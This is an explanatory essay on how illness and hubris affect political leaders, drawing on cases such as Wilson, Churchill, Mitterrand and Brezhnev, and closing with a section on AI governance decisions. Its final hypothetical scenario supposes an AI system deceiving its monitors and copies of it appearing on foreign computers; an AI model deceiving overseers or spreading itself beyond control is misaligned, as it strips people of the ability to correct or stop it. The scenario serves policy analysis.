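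It is also unclear what "we" means. In *The Self-Magnification of British Leaders*, Brown and James searched prime ministers' party conference speeches from 1946 to 2024 for claims such as "I decided". They treat "we" as a common sign of collective leadership, as in the speeches of Attlee, who credited policy to his cabinet and party. By their measure, personal claims to have made policy jumped most with Major, the modest leader in the study by Garrard and colleagues. Counting "I" can mislead too. In 1967 Harold Wilson used it seven times in a few lines while explaining that he could not give orders to local councillors.

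Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022), in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, used machine learning to avoid choosing the telltale words beforehand. They divided chief executives into hubristic and non-hubristic groups and had a program learn which patterns of speech separated the two. They report that such programs can tell the groups apart. A related doctoral thesis, Akstinaite's *Use of linguistic markers in the identification and analysis*, used data from six hubristic executives and five others, with an average of 3,000 to 5,000 words from each. With groups that small, a program may learn the vocabulary of particular companies or people instead of signs of hubris.

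A program trained this way also can't correct the labels it learns from. If researchers call executives hubristic because their companies collapsed, the program will learn how those executives talked, whether or not power had changed them. *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris* acknowledges that no causal link between hubris and destructive outcomes can be proved, and describes the damage as an unintended consequence that hubris invites.

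### Experiments on power

Researchers who study leaders can't easily separate the effects of power from the personalities of people who win it. Psychologists can do so in a laboratory by assigning power at random. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and three colleagues asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. An E that reads correctly from the student's own point of view looks backwards to everyone else. A third of the students who wrote about having power drew the E from their own point of view, compared with 12% of those who wrote about someone having power over them.

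Galinsky and his colleagues concluded that power makes people less likely to take another person's perspective. But this experiment had only 57 students and no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen because students who recalled being powerless became unusually attentive to how they looked. In 2014 Jeremy Hogeveen and two colleagues used a similar writing task, then showed people a video of a hand squeezing a ball. The brain's motor system responded less to the video in those who had written about having power. This response is a very basic reaction to someone else's movement, which is very different from understanding a foreign leader's fears.

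Later results have been inconsistent. Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues found in 2009 that people in a high-power condition judged other people's feelings more accurately. The evidence for related claims about posture is weaker. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed their hormones and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it with 200 people in 2015, participants again said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and risk-taking did not change.

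Experimenters can therefore easily make people feel powerful in a laboratory, but the effect on how well those people understand others seems to depend on the task and on how they see their role. None of these experiments reproduces anything like ten years in office, which could have a much larger effect or a different one.

Evidence about the brain is even less direct. Owen cites an experiment on 35 patients with Parkinson's disease. Those who took a placebo released dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and movement, if they had been told there was a 75% chance it was the real drug. He suspects that a leader's expectation of success might have a similar effect. *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025) proposes that the chronic stress of leadership depletes dopamine and related chemicals, which disturbs the circuits at the front of the brain that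 help people make decisions. Both are hypotheses, and testing them would require measurements from leaders before and after they gained power.

### Selten's revision

Owen (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, accepted that his criteria needed expert criticism and welcomed a proposal by the psychiatrist Gerald Russell to recast them. Selten's revision of 2023 goes further. He replaces the list of 14 with a personality change that has no physical cause and follows substantial power or overwhelming success. It has two required parts:

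1. Grandiosity must appear or markedly increase. Selten notes that 12 of the original 14 criteria already refer to it.
2. At least one kind of poor self-control must also appear or markedly increase: irresponsibility, impulsiveness, recklessness or lack of planning. Selten adds this because an arrogant person who can restrain himself does little harm.

The revised definition is better because vanity and use of the royal "we" would not be enough for a diagnosis. It also requires that the leader has changed. Unlike Owen, Selten would allow the diagnosis in someone who already had a personality disorder. This covers leaders whose existing faults became much worse in office, but makes it harder to tell how much of their behaviour is due to power.

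Selten admits that leaders with the syndrome are very unlikely to cooperate with an examination. To check a diagnosis, several psychiatrists usually observe the same interview and compare their conclusions. They can't do this without an interview, and there are no figures on how often independent experts would agree that a particular leader has hubris syndrome.

Selten suggests two ways around the problem. Researchers could recruit successful young politicians and business people who agree to be followed for years, or a group of experts could monitor heads of government who have held office for more than eight or ten years. The first approach would be much more informative because it would record what people were like before they gained power, but it would be slow, and few of the recruits would ever lead a country. He already favours a worldwide limit of eight years in power.

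### Objections and replies

Critics have good reason to suspect that people apply the label after a policy has failed. Selten's opening examples are Napoleon's invasion of Russia and Mao's Great Leap Forward, which both ended in disaster. Chamberlain is remembered for appeasing Hitler, and Bush and Blair for the Iraq war. Owen was also a political rival of Thatcher, having led a smaller opposition party while she was in office. A fairer test would have several historians rate successful and unsuccessful leaders from records up to a certain date, without knowing what happened next, and compare the ratings.

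Owen's best reply is that some witnesses notice the change before anyone knows the outcome. In the summer of 1940 Clementine Churchill wrote to her husband that his colleagues found him so contemptuous that soon "no ideas, good or bad, will be forthcoming". She had known him for more than thirty years and could compare him with his former self. Her letter is good evidence that power and strain can quickly change a leader's manner. It is weaker evidence for a lasting disorder, because Owen thinks her warning helped to check Churchill's hubris and that he never developed the syndrome.

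The overlap with narcissism is harder to answer, since seven of the 14 criteria also describe narcissistic personality disorder, a pattern of grandiosity and lack of empathy that usually begins by early adulthood. Owen and Selten reply that hubris syndrome starts much later, in people who had functioned well. But an ambitious politician may hide his contempt for others while he needs their votes and show it once he is secure. Biographers would mistake this change in behaviour for a change in personality. Owen adds that narcissism is less stable than its definition implies, since only about half of patients still have the diagnosis at follow-up. This further blurs the boundary between the two conditions.

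MacSuibhne objects to calling hubris an illness. He observes that it fits psychiatry's usual procedure for validating a diagnosis quite well, but that the procedure consists of things psychiatrists do, such as describing cases and excluding other disorders, and can't establish what counts as an illness. Owen is willing to leave that question open. For him, a syndrome is only a set of symptoms that occur together more often than apart, and doctors may prefer to call this one an occupational hazard. This is reasonable, but he then has to show that the 14 symptoms do occur together, which a handful of cases chosen by two judges can't do.

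Freedman makes the most important objection for explaining a crisis, which is that even if a leader is hubristic, his state of mind doesn't by itself explain what he decided. Healthy leaders also make bad decisions, and other traits, such as indecision, can be dangerous too. In 1978 the Shah of Iran, who was dying of cancer, hesitated between opening up politics and crushing the protests against him, and did neither. Freedman notes that officials may prefer an arrogant but decisive leader to an extremely cautious one.

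Owen's own account of Franklin Roosevelt suggests that a long time in power could also damage decisions because a leader may lose the advisers who criticise him frankly. For years Roosevelt's adviser Louis Howe had called him a "damned fool" to his face when he thought it necessary. Howe died in April 1936. The following February Roosevelt announced a plan to add six judges to the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his reforms, and in July the Senate rejected it by 70 votes to 20. Owen thinks Howe's death probably explains why Roosevelt misjudged the Senate so badly.

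If Owen is right about Howe, Roosevelt needed a blunt adviser more than psychiatric treatment. Researchers could try to distinguish isolation from a change of personality by studying what happens when someone as blunt as Howe joins a long-serving leader's staff. An isolated leader should start making better decisions, while one with hubris syndrome should ignore or fire the newcomer.

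## What the cases share: who noticed, and why they kept quiet

Doctors, relatives and personal staff often know within days that a leader is impaired, while the public may not find out for years. The table compares ten leaders, including Winston Churchill, who had a stroke as British prime minister in 1953, and François Mitterrand, who had cancer for almost all of his 14 years as French president. It omits Reagan, Biden and Trump because nobody has established that any of them was impaired in office. The last column gives the most likely effect in each case, though several of these are open to dispute.

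| Leader | Impairment | Who knew first | When the public learned | Who acted in his place | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 1919–21 | Stroke | His wife and doctors | After four months | His wife and secretary, often nobody | Rigid on the treaty, many missing decisions |
| Churchill, 1953 | Stroke | Doctors, family, private office | After about a month, though aides denied it | Aides, his son-in-law, senior ministers | Missing decisions for some weeks |
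| Eden, 1956 | Fevers, stimulants, sedatives | Doctors | The illness at the time, the stimulants decades later | Nobody, until ministers ran the withdrawal | Possibly rash |
| Kennedy, 1961 | Pain, amphetamine | Doctors and his brother | After decades | Nobody | None that anyone can show |
| Nixon, October 1973 | Distress, probably drink | Kissinger and Haig | After years | Seven unelected officials | Capture by aides for a night |
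| Mao, 1974–76 | Motor disease, failing heart and lungs | Doctors and attendants | Mostly after his death | Deng, then Hua, on routine business | Missing decisions, some capture |
| Brezhnev, 1974–82 | Diseased arteries, sedatives | Doctors, then the Politburo | By rumour within months, never officially in his lifetime | Andropov, Gromyko and the defence minister | Missing decisions, capture by colleagues |
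| Andropov, 1983–84 | Kidney failure | Doctors | After about a year, when he died | Ustinov and Chernenko | Missing decisions |
| Bourguiba, 1987 | Probably dementia | Staff and ministers | From television, before any announcement | Ben Ali, who deposed him | Erratic, possibly rash |
| Mitterrand, 1981–95 | Cancer, possibly impaired from late 1994 | Doctors | After 11 years | The prime minister's government | Missing decisions, if any |

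The most common effect of illness in these cases was that leaders failed to make decisions, and the cases of rash decisions are all doubtful. A stroke or a failing organ takes away the energy a leader needs to start anything, whereas a leader on stimulants can still act. But ten cases are too few to establish a rule, and because they are famous, they are not a representative sample.

The people who noticed first mostly owed their positions to the leader and had no authority to replace him. Those with more authority kept quiet because he could still dismiss them. Dismissing someone takes only a few words, so a failing leader can do it when he can do little else. Wilson, from his sickroom, forced out Lansing. Mao, barely able to speak, brought down Deng. Brezhnev kept control of appointments after giving up most other work.

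### The captive king and his court

*When Illness Strikes the Leader*, by Jerrold Post and Robert Robins, describes the most dangerous form of this dependence. An ailing leader needs help to hide his condition, so his helpers begin to choose his visitors and papers, and then to settle small matters for him. They soon have power that no successor would let them keep, and they have taken part in a deception. The leader can't expose them without exposing himself. The publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online calls this "a fatal embrace" between a captive king and a captive court, and links it to closed societies with no clear way to choose a successor.

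Brezhnev's last years fit this description well. Wilson's case fits less well because the United States had a vice president. But the country had no rule for declaring a president disabled, so Wilson's wife and doctor could still keep him in office. An open society can therefore also have a captive king, at least until the next election.

An ailing leader who rarely appears in public may still be governing quietly, so his absence doesn't prove that others control him. RANE's *Taking the Pulse of World Leaders* (2016) reasonably suggested that Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, might be a prop for his inner circle, since he was seldom seen. Better evidence would be whether he ever made decisions against the interests of the people around him. Mao made such a decision when he chose Hua over the radicals, so he was less of a captive than his condition implied.

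Gatekeepers also change who advises a sick leader. Post (2014) argues in *Selfobjects* that leaders with healthy self-esteem want advisers who challenge them. A gatekeeper protecting a sick man prefers advisers who don't, because an argument might tire the leader or reveal how little he can follow. Whatever Edith Wilson's motives, her gatekeeping meant that her husband heard fewer objections.

### Churchill's stroke, June 1953

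Churchill was 78 when he had a stroke on the evening of 23 June 1953. He chaired the cabinet the next morning, and ministers noticed little except that he was pale and quiet. His left side then grew weaker, and his staff took him to Chartwell, his house in Kent. His doctor, Lord Moran, at first feared he would die within days.

Churchill's private secretary, Jock Colville, told three friends who controlled newspapers, Lord Camrose, Lord Beaverbrook and Brendan Bracken, and they persuaded the rest of the British press not to report the stroke. Churchill's doctor, Lord Moran, and the neurologist Russell Brain drafted a bulletin that mentioned a disturbance of the circulation in the brain. Senior ministers cut that phrase, and the published version said only that the prime minister needed a complete rest.

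For most of a month, Colville wrote later, he and his colleagues handled requests from ministers and departments "entirely ignorant of the Prime Minister's incapacity", as The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him. Churchill's son-in-law, Christopher Soames, took over much of the daily management of Downing Street, according to the International Churchill Society. Rab Butler, the chancellor of the exchequer, led the government without the title of acting prime minister. Meanwhile Churchill had told the American president. On 1 July he sent Dwight Eisenhower a "most secret and personal" letter, now in the Churchill Archives Centre, which described the stroke and also disclosed an earlier one in 1949. (The Inquirer is therefore wrong that Eisenhower did not know.)

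The stroke stayed secret abroad for only about a month, until Time magazine reported that Churchill had had a slight stroke and a mild relapse. On 17 September people close to him were still dismissing such stories as baseless and blaming "excessive fatigue", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Churchill's Health*. In March 1955 Churchill told the House of Commons that a sudden illness had paralysed him.

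Churchill recovered well, though accounts differ on how quickly. The International Churchill Society says his speech was impaired for at least two months. Mather (2016), in *A Medical Analysis of the New Drama from ITV*, says it was impaired for several days, and finds no support in the doctors' files for claims of total paralysis or a befuddled mind. On 10 October Churchill gave a successful speech to his party's conference, which quietened the calls for him to retire. Moran had given him an amphetamine for it, after a trial dose to check for ill effects. "It cleared my head and gave me great confidence," Churchill told him. His ability to perform for an hour with that help was poor evidence that he could do the job.

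Nobody has named a bad decision that resulted from the stroke. One reason is that Churchill was already doing little outside foreign affairs and defence. King (2016), in *British Prime Ministers Since 1945*, writes that the government "largely ran itself" from 1951 to 1955. In February 1952, more than a year before the stroke, ministers argued for four hours over whether to let the pound float, and Churchill hardly took part. The cabinet was also used to overruling him. It had turned down one of his proposals on steel and another on the Suez Canal at its first meeting.

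King found one decision, a major one, on which Churchill bypassed the cabinet. In June 1954 a committee Churchill chaired decided that Britain would build a hydrogen bomb. When he told the full cabinet three weeks later, the leader of the House of Commons, Harry Crookshank, protested and began to walk out. King thinks Churchill probably feared a leak. The cabinet would almost certainly have agreed anyway, and no evidence connects his secrecy with his health.

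Party interest helps to explain the silence about Churchill's illness in 1953. Eden, the chosen successor, was recovering from surgery. Brain (2000), in *Encounters with Winston Churchill*, notes that if Churchill had resigned, the Queen would probably have had to ask Butler to form a government. Anyone who wanted Eden as the next prime minister therefore had a reason to help Churchill stay. The plan to keep Churchill in office worked because he got better, which nobody could have known when they agreed to it.

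### The doctor's two loyalties

A doctor who treats a head of government must keep his condition confidential, as with any patient. Patients who expect their doctors to talk will hide their symptoms, and a leader has more reason than most to hide them. But the doctor may also be the only person who knows that the country has no functioning leader. The leader's power over his doctors makes this conflict worse, since he can dismiss them or find one who prescribes what he wants.

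Doctors have divided their loyalty in different ways. In 1830 George IV's physician, Sir Henry Halford, put the government first, the patient second and the public last. By 27 April he had told the prime minister that the king had heart disease and would soon have fluid in his chest. He gave the king his candid opinion only in late May, and he worded the public bulletins cautiously throughout. A medical journal's review, *On the Influence of Some of the Diseases of the Body*, described his conduct as needing no defence. Cary Grayson, by contrast, told Wilson's cabinet that the president had indigestion.

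Mitterrand's doctor, Claude Gubler, kept his patient's cancer secret for more than a decade and later described the concealment in a book. After his election in May 1981, Mitterrand promised a health bulletin every six months. That November, examinations showed that he had cancer. According to the book, his statistical life expectancy was between three months and three years, and Mitterrand ordered that the public should know nothing. A private laboratory ran his tests under a false name, and Gubler signed bulletins that left out the disease. Voters re-elected Mitterrand in 1988 without knowing about the cancer, which officials disclosed only in 1992.

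Gubler's book, *Le Grand Secret*, went on sale on 17 January 1996, nine days after Mitterrand died. A court stopped its distribution the next day at the family's request, after readers had bought about 40,000 copies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Bans Book by Mitterrand's Doctor on Illness*, Gubler's lawyer argued that the public had a right to know about a president's health. In July a criminal court gave Gubler a four-month suspended sentence for breaching professional secrecy. The European Court of Human Rights' *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004) quotes a Paris civil court's reasoning that doctors may not become "guarantors of the proper functioning of State institutions".

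Gubler could sign misleading bulletins for years with Mitterrand's approval, but he committed a crime when he corrected them. Under French law, even the patient could not release a doctor from his duty of secrecy, so the publisher failed when it argued that Mitterrand had done so by asking for public bulletins. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the temporary ban on the book, imposed days after Mitterrand's death, but held that making it permanent violated freedom of expression. The court considered the health of a serving president a proper subject of public debate.

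Gubler's evidence about the cancer is strong, since the medical facts were not seriously disputed. His claim that Mitterrand could no longer do his job by late 1994 is less certain, because Mitterrand had dismissed him that year, other people were publicly criticising the president's treatment, and Gubler published partly to defend his own reputation. For most of the 14 years, the secret illness may not have affected Mitterrand's judgment at all.

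After Churchill died in 1965, his doctors also had to choose whether to disclose what they knew about his health. Moran published his account in May 1966 without the family's permission, and the British Medical Association objected. Brain, who had seen Churchill 20 times, thought secrecy was a sound principle but that a doctor could face "a conflict of obligations". He left his own record to be published when it would harm nobody, and his son published it in 2000. Moran had dated Brain's first visit more than seven months too late, an error that Brain's record corrects.

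If doctors disclose a leader's illness only after his death, historians can use the information, but it comes too late for the cabinet. The independent assessments that the New Zealand researchers propose would partly solve this problem, because the doctor who treats the leader would not also have to certify his fitness for office.

### Why supporters desert a dying leader

Leaders also hide illness because the people who keep them in power may abandon them. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) explains this with two numbers. S is the number of people with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader, and W is the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support the leader must keep. In a dictatorship that holds rigged elections, S may include every adult while W is a few hundred officers and officials.

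Leaders win support with public goods, such as roads, which everyone enjoys, and with private rewards, such as money and posts, which go only to their coalition. When the coalition is small, private rewards take few resources to provide and supporters depend on them heavily, so supporters who lose their place in the coalition lose a great deal.

Suppose a general is deciding whether to back a challenger. A new leader can pick his W supporters from all S people, so the general's chance of a lasting place is W/S. The present leader has been in office for years and has already removed the people he distrusts, so the general is safe for as long as that leader lives. If the leader survives to the next period with probability h, the general's chance of keeping his place is:

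h + (1 − h)W/S

The first term covers the case where the leader lives. In the second he dies, his successor chooses a new coalition, and the general is back to W/S. Subtracting W/S, his chance under the challenger, gives the incumbent's advantage:

h(1 − W/S)

| W/S | Leader's chance of surviving (h) | Supporter's chance with the leader | Supporter's chance with a challenger | Incumbent's advantage |
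|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.10 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Illness reduces both leaders' advantage by the same share, 58%. But the leader with the small coalition starts with a larger advantage, so his falls by 0.495, compared with 0.275 for the other. Each lost point also matters more to him, because his supporters' places are worth more. He can keep them loyal by paying them more now, or he can keep them from finding out, which is cheaper. The Hoover Institution uses the same reasoning to explain why Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Meles Zenawi of Ethiopia went abroad for treatment, since doctors at home might have talked.

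This is compatible with Post and Robins's view that the inner circle will cling to a dying leader, though the two seem to conflict. Even when h is 0.4, the general has a 46% chance of keeping his place with the old leader and a 10% chance with a challenger. He will desert only if the challenger offers him enough immediately or can convince him that his place is safe. Nobody made Brezhnev's colleagues such an offer, and Ben Ali didn't need one because Tunisia's constitution made him the successor.

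Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the Shah of Iran as a chronically ill ruler whose supporters stood aside in 1979, but he is a doubtful example. He tried to keep his cancer secret, and according to Freedman, it was only late in 1978 that people began to suspect he was deteriorating. His indecision confused even loyal supporters, who could have given up on him without expecting him to die.

### The records of 1,473 leaders

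To test the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extended a standard database of national leaders through 2016. They used obituaries to classify the causes of death of the 1,048 leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. Of these, 446 died of a chronic illness, such as cancer, that close supporters would probably have noticed. Another 122 died of something acute, such as an infection, that nobody could have foreseen. Most of the rest were killed or died of causes that were hard to classify.

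Each leader then received a score for closeness to death, which was 1 in the year of death, 1/2 the year before, 1/3 the year before that, and 0 if death was more than five years away. A statistical model estimated how the score affected a leader's risk of losing office to domestic causes, after allowing for age, economic growth and the type of political system. The model covered 1,473 leaders, 1,220 of whom lost office this way.

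In the year a leader died of a chronic illness, his risk of losing office before his death was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. For leaders who died of other natural causes, the risk was about 2.5 times as high. In the year before a death from chronic illness, the risk of removal by normal procedures rose by about 70%. The risk of a coup or revolution rose by a similar amount, but that increase was not statistically significant.

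These figures support a link between approaching death and losing power, but they are weaker evidence that supporters deserted. The count of normal removals includes retirements, so a prime minister who resigned because he was dying may be counted with those whose parties abandoned them. Losing office may also hasten death, especially if the successor imprisons the old leader. If supporters deserted because they expected the leader to die, unforeseeable deaths should have had little effect. The gap between 2.5 and nearly four is in the predicted direction, but small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates.

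In the paper's abstract, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith emphasise autocracies, where they say the expectation of death greatly increases the risk of overthrow. But when they directly tested whether the effect of illness depended on the size of the coalition, they found no significant difference. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested a rival explanation, that sick leaders lose power because they govern badly, in which case economic growth should fall as a leader nears death. In 7,096 yearly records from 166 countries, growth was instead about 2.2 percentage points higher in the year a leader died of a chronic illness than the same country's record would otherwise predict. They attribute this to dying leaders spending more on their supporters and loosening political controls.

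The growth result counts against any simple claim that ill leaders govern worse, but it may partly reflect which leaders remained in office. Growth helps leaders keep power and illness makes that harder, so the sick leaders who lasted long enough to appear in the data would tend to be those with strong economies. Most of the chronic illnesses were probably also ones that can leave thinking intact, such as cancer and heart disease. And a crisis may depend on what the leader decides in one night, whereas a year's growth depends on millions of people, many of whom can carry on without him.

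The closeness score is also a poor measure of impairment because an impaired leader can live for years. Wilson would score only 1/6 in 1919, the year of his stroke, because he lived until 1924. Bourguiba would score 0 in 1987, because he lived for more than 12 years after Ben Ali declared him incapable. He would therefore count as healthy in this data, although his is one of the clearest cases of a leader being removed for failing mental powers.

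### Whether democracies notice sooner

Freedman argues that democracies have better ways to restrain an ill leader and to support him when he can't work. Churchill's cabinet supported him, and Eden's restrained him. But in the cases above, democracies were not clearly better at noticing the illness. American voters learned of Wilson's stroke after four months, and French voters learned of Mitterrand's cancer after 11 years. Soviet viewers could see Brezhnev's decline on television, though nobody was free to discuss it in print.

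Elections can even give leaders a reason to hide illness. In early 1944 doctors found that Franklin Roosevelt had severe heart disease, with an enlarged heart and a blood pressure of 186/108. *Stricken Before Election* describes how he, his doctors and his advisers kept this from the public to win him a fourth term. He died less than three months into it. Dictators also hide illness to stay in power, but from perhaps a few hundred people who could overthrow them rather than from millions of voters.

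Democracies are better at replacing leaders, whether or not anyone has noticed an illness. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, 13% of leaders with the smallest coalitions died in office, compared with 3% of those with the largest. This is partly because leaders with the smallest coalitions stayed longer, 5.2 years on average against 3.1. But they also died at a higher rate per year in office, about 2.5% against 0.9%. Modern medicine explains some of that difference, since democracies have been more common in recent decades.

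Lists of known concealments can't show whether people notice a leader's illness sooner in democracies or in dictatorships. WBEZ's *What Happens When Political Leaders Get Sick?* names nine democratic leaders who hid an illness, from Wilson to Ariel Sharon of Israel, but only because their secrets came out. Suppose 100 leaders in democracies and 100 in dictatorships each hide a serious illness, and the truth eventually emerges in 80 of the democracies but only 20 of the dictatorships. Historians would know of four times as many cases in democracies, although concealment was equally common. The secrets kept longest are also the most likely to be missing, so the average time to discovery among known cases is shorter than the average for all cases, and the gap is probably larger for dictatorships.

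A useful study would start with a list of leaders chosen without regard to their health, as Nick Wilson and his colleagues did with the dead leaders of nuclear-armed states. For each leader, researchers would search medical files and private diaries, and record when symptoms began, when the inner circle knew and when the public knew. They would classify a leader whose files remain closed as unknown rather than healthy. They would also have to count false alarms, because an observer who keeps reporting that a leader is dying, as the CIA did with Mao, will always seem to have noticed early.

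## What an impaired leader would mean for decisions about advanced AI

Heads of state don't make most decisions about artificial intelligence. Companies choose what to build and when to release it, and government agencies write most of the rules. But a few of the most serious decisions would reach a head of state, and the two countries furthest ahead in AI have leaders aged 80 and 73. Nobody has shown that any leader made a major decision about AI while impaired, so claims about how an impaired leader would behave are inferences from earlier crises.

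### Which decisions reach the top

The table lists five kinds of decision that could reach the leaders of the United States and China in 2026. The entries for China are less certain, because outsiders see little of how its leadership works.

| Decision | United States | China | If the leader does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law on AI | The president signs or vetoes it. | Party leaders approve the plan and the legislature passes it. | An American bill becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, unless Congress has adjourned. A Chinese one probably waits. |
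| An emergency order to a company | The president gives it, under laws whose reach is disputed. | Party leaders can act through agencies. | The company carries on. |
| Military use of AI | The president decides on war, and defence officials approve most weapons. | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, decides. | Commanders follow existing rules. |
| Retaliation for an AI-enabled attack | The president decides. | Xi decides, probably with a few colleagues. | Agencies defend their networks but do not strike back. |
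| An agreement with the rival | The president decides. | Xi decides. | Officials keep talking but can't make the big concessions. |

Illness in a leader has most often left decisions unmade. While ill, Woodrow Wilson let 28 bills become law without his signature, and a bill on AI could become law in the same way.

American companies decide for themselves whether a new model is safe to release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking them to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The process is voluntary, according to Williams (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order*. China's Cyberspace Administration has required companies since 2023 to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment.

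Emergency orders are the least settled of the five. The main American law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad power to direct industry for national defence. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make the AI company Anthropic drop limits on how its Claude models could be used, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 27 February Trump himself ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools.

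According to the legal website Lawfare, Congress designed the act's compulsory powers for steel mills and tank factories, so their use against an AI company depends heavily on what the government demands. The latest extension Lawfare mentions ran through September 2026, and any later order would need another renewal. According to a separate Lawfare analysis, the act probably doesn't give a president a stable basis for compulsory vetting of AI models, and courts would probably reject the use of two other emergency laws. A president who wanted to halt a dangerous system might therefore need the company's cooperation.

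The legal division of labour doesn't always hold in practice. The Commerce Department issues export licences for advanced chips, but in December 2025 Trump himself announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. If a president likes to settle such matters personally, more decisions depend on his condition than the law requires.

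Agreements with a rival depend most of all on the leaders. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after three days of talks in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed on a memorandum about crisis communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the working groups, although the summit produced no breakthrough. Two months later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In October 1973, Brezhnev's warning reached Washington promptly, but Kissinger and Haig had to decide who would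 answer it.

### Who may be in office

Trump's term runs until January 2029, when he will be 82. Xi turned 73 in June 2026, and China removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. China publishes almost nothing about Xi's health, whereas Trump's doctors have at least reported his scores on a cognitive test.

Forecasts differ widely on whether these two leaders would face the hardest decisions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest reason is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before and that roughly 80%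 of the acceleration comes from AI.

A much larger panel expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions.

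The two forecasts describe different milestones, and an AI company could be using a superhuman AI researcher internally years before anyone sold a system that met the panel's definition. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's estimate appeared. But these differences are too small to explain a gap of more than 20 years. If Lifland and colleagues are right, Trump and Xi will very probably be in office when the first such systems arrive. In 2050, the panel's median forecast, Trump would be 104 and Xi 97, so the health of future leaders would matter more, and governments would have time to improve how they check it. The panel's experts also gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039.

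### A hypothetical 48 hours

Suppose an American AI system runs hospital schedules, payments and military supply. Government testers report that it may be deceiving the people who monitor it. They put the chance that it is dangerous at 15%, while the company's scientists put it at 5%. In 48 hours the company will let the system begin designing its own successor, and after that nobody is confident they could stop it. The company will obey the president, who has three options: leave the system running, cut its links to outside networks while the hospital and payment work continues, or shut it down.

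This case is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. Let the disruption from a full shutdown cost 1 unit, and let the harm from a dangerous system that nobody restrains cost 20. Cutting the links costs 0.2 and prevents 80% of that harm. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected costs are:

- leave it running: 20*p*
- cut the links: 0.2 + 4*p*
- shut it down: 1

| Option | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15% | *p* = 50% |
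|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Cut the links | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Shut it down | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The president doesn't have to settle the technical argument, because cutting the links has the lowest expected loss under both estimates, as it does for any *p* between 1.25% and 20%. At hour 30, the testers find copies of the system on computers in an allied country, and both groups raise their estimate to 50%. Shutting the system down is now the best choice. A good decision therefore requires the leader to look for a third option, revise his choice 20 hours later and make sure that someone carries it out.

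A president with Wilson's stroke could read the reports and joke with the testers, and they would leave reassured. Suppose he had promised never to switch off an American system. At hour 10 he might reject cutting the links as a betrayal of principle, as Wilson rejected the Senate's reservations. But a healthy Wilson might have done the same, so the stroke would do most of its damage at hour 30, when he would treat the new evidence as another demand to give in. His wife might also turn away the tester who brought it. The system would keep running, with an expected loss of 10 instead of 1.

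**Mao.** A leader in Mao's condition in 1976 would depend on a secretary to explain the dispute and an interpreter to pass on his answer. The probability estimates would likely not reach him. He might hear that some experts wanted to stop the machine and others thought it safe, and reply that officials should be careful. Each side would then quote him to support its position. If nobody mentioned the option of cutting the links, he couldn't ask for it. His one advantage is that officials would obey at once if he managed to give a clear order.

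Brezhnev's ministers would agree on a paper beforehand and give it to him to sign. If they chose to cut the links, the first decision would be a good one. At hour 30 someone would have to tell a colleague that the agreed plan no longer worked, but the ministers avoided challenging one another in their own fields, so the links would stay cut and the system would keep running, for a loss of 2.2. If the ministers could not agree on a paper, Brezhnev might receive nothing to sign and the deadline would pass.

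A leader on Anthony Eden's mixture of stimulants and sedatives would be more likely to decide too early and consult too few people. He might order a full shutdown in the first few hours, which would be only slightly worse than the best option, though he would be right by luck. His worst mistake could come after the discovery abroad, if he ordered a secret cyber operation against the ally's computers and assumed the ally would forgive him, as Eden assumed Eisenhower would.

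With these numbers, the passive and rigid leaders do more harm than the rash one. After a false missile warning, the rash leader would probably do the most harm. The ranking depends on the assumption that the system keeps running unless the leader acts. If the system could not begin the dangerous step without the leader's signature, Brezhnev's passivity would be fairly safe.

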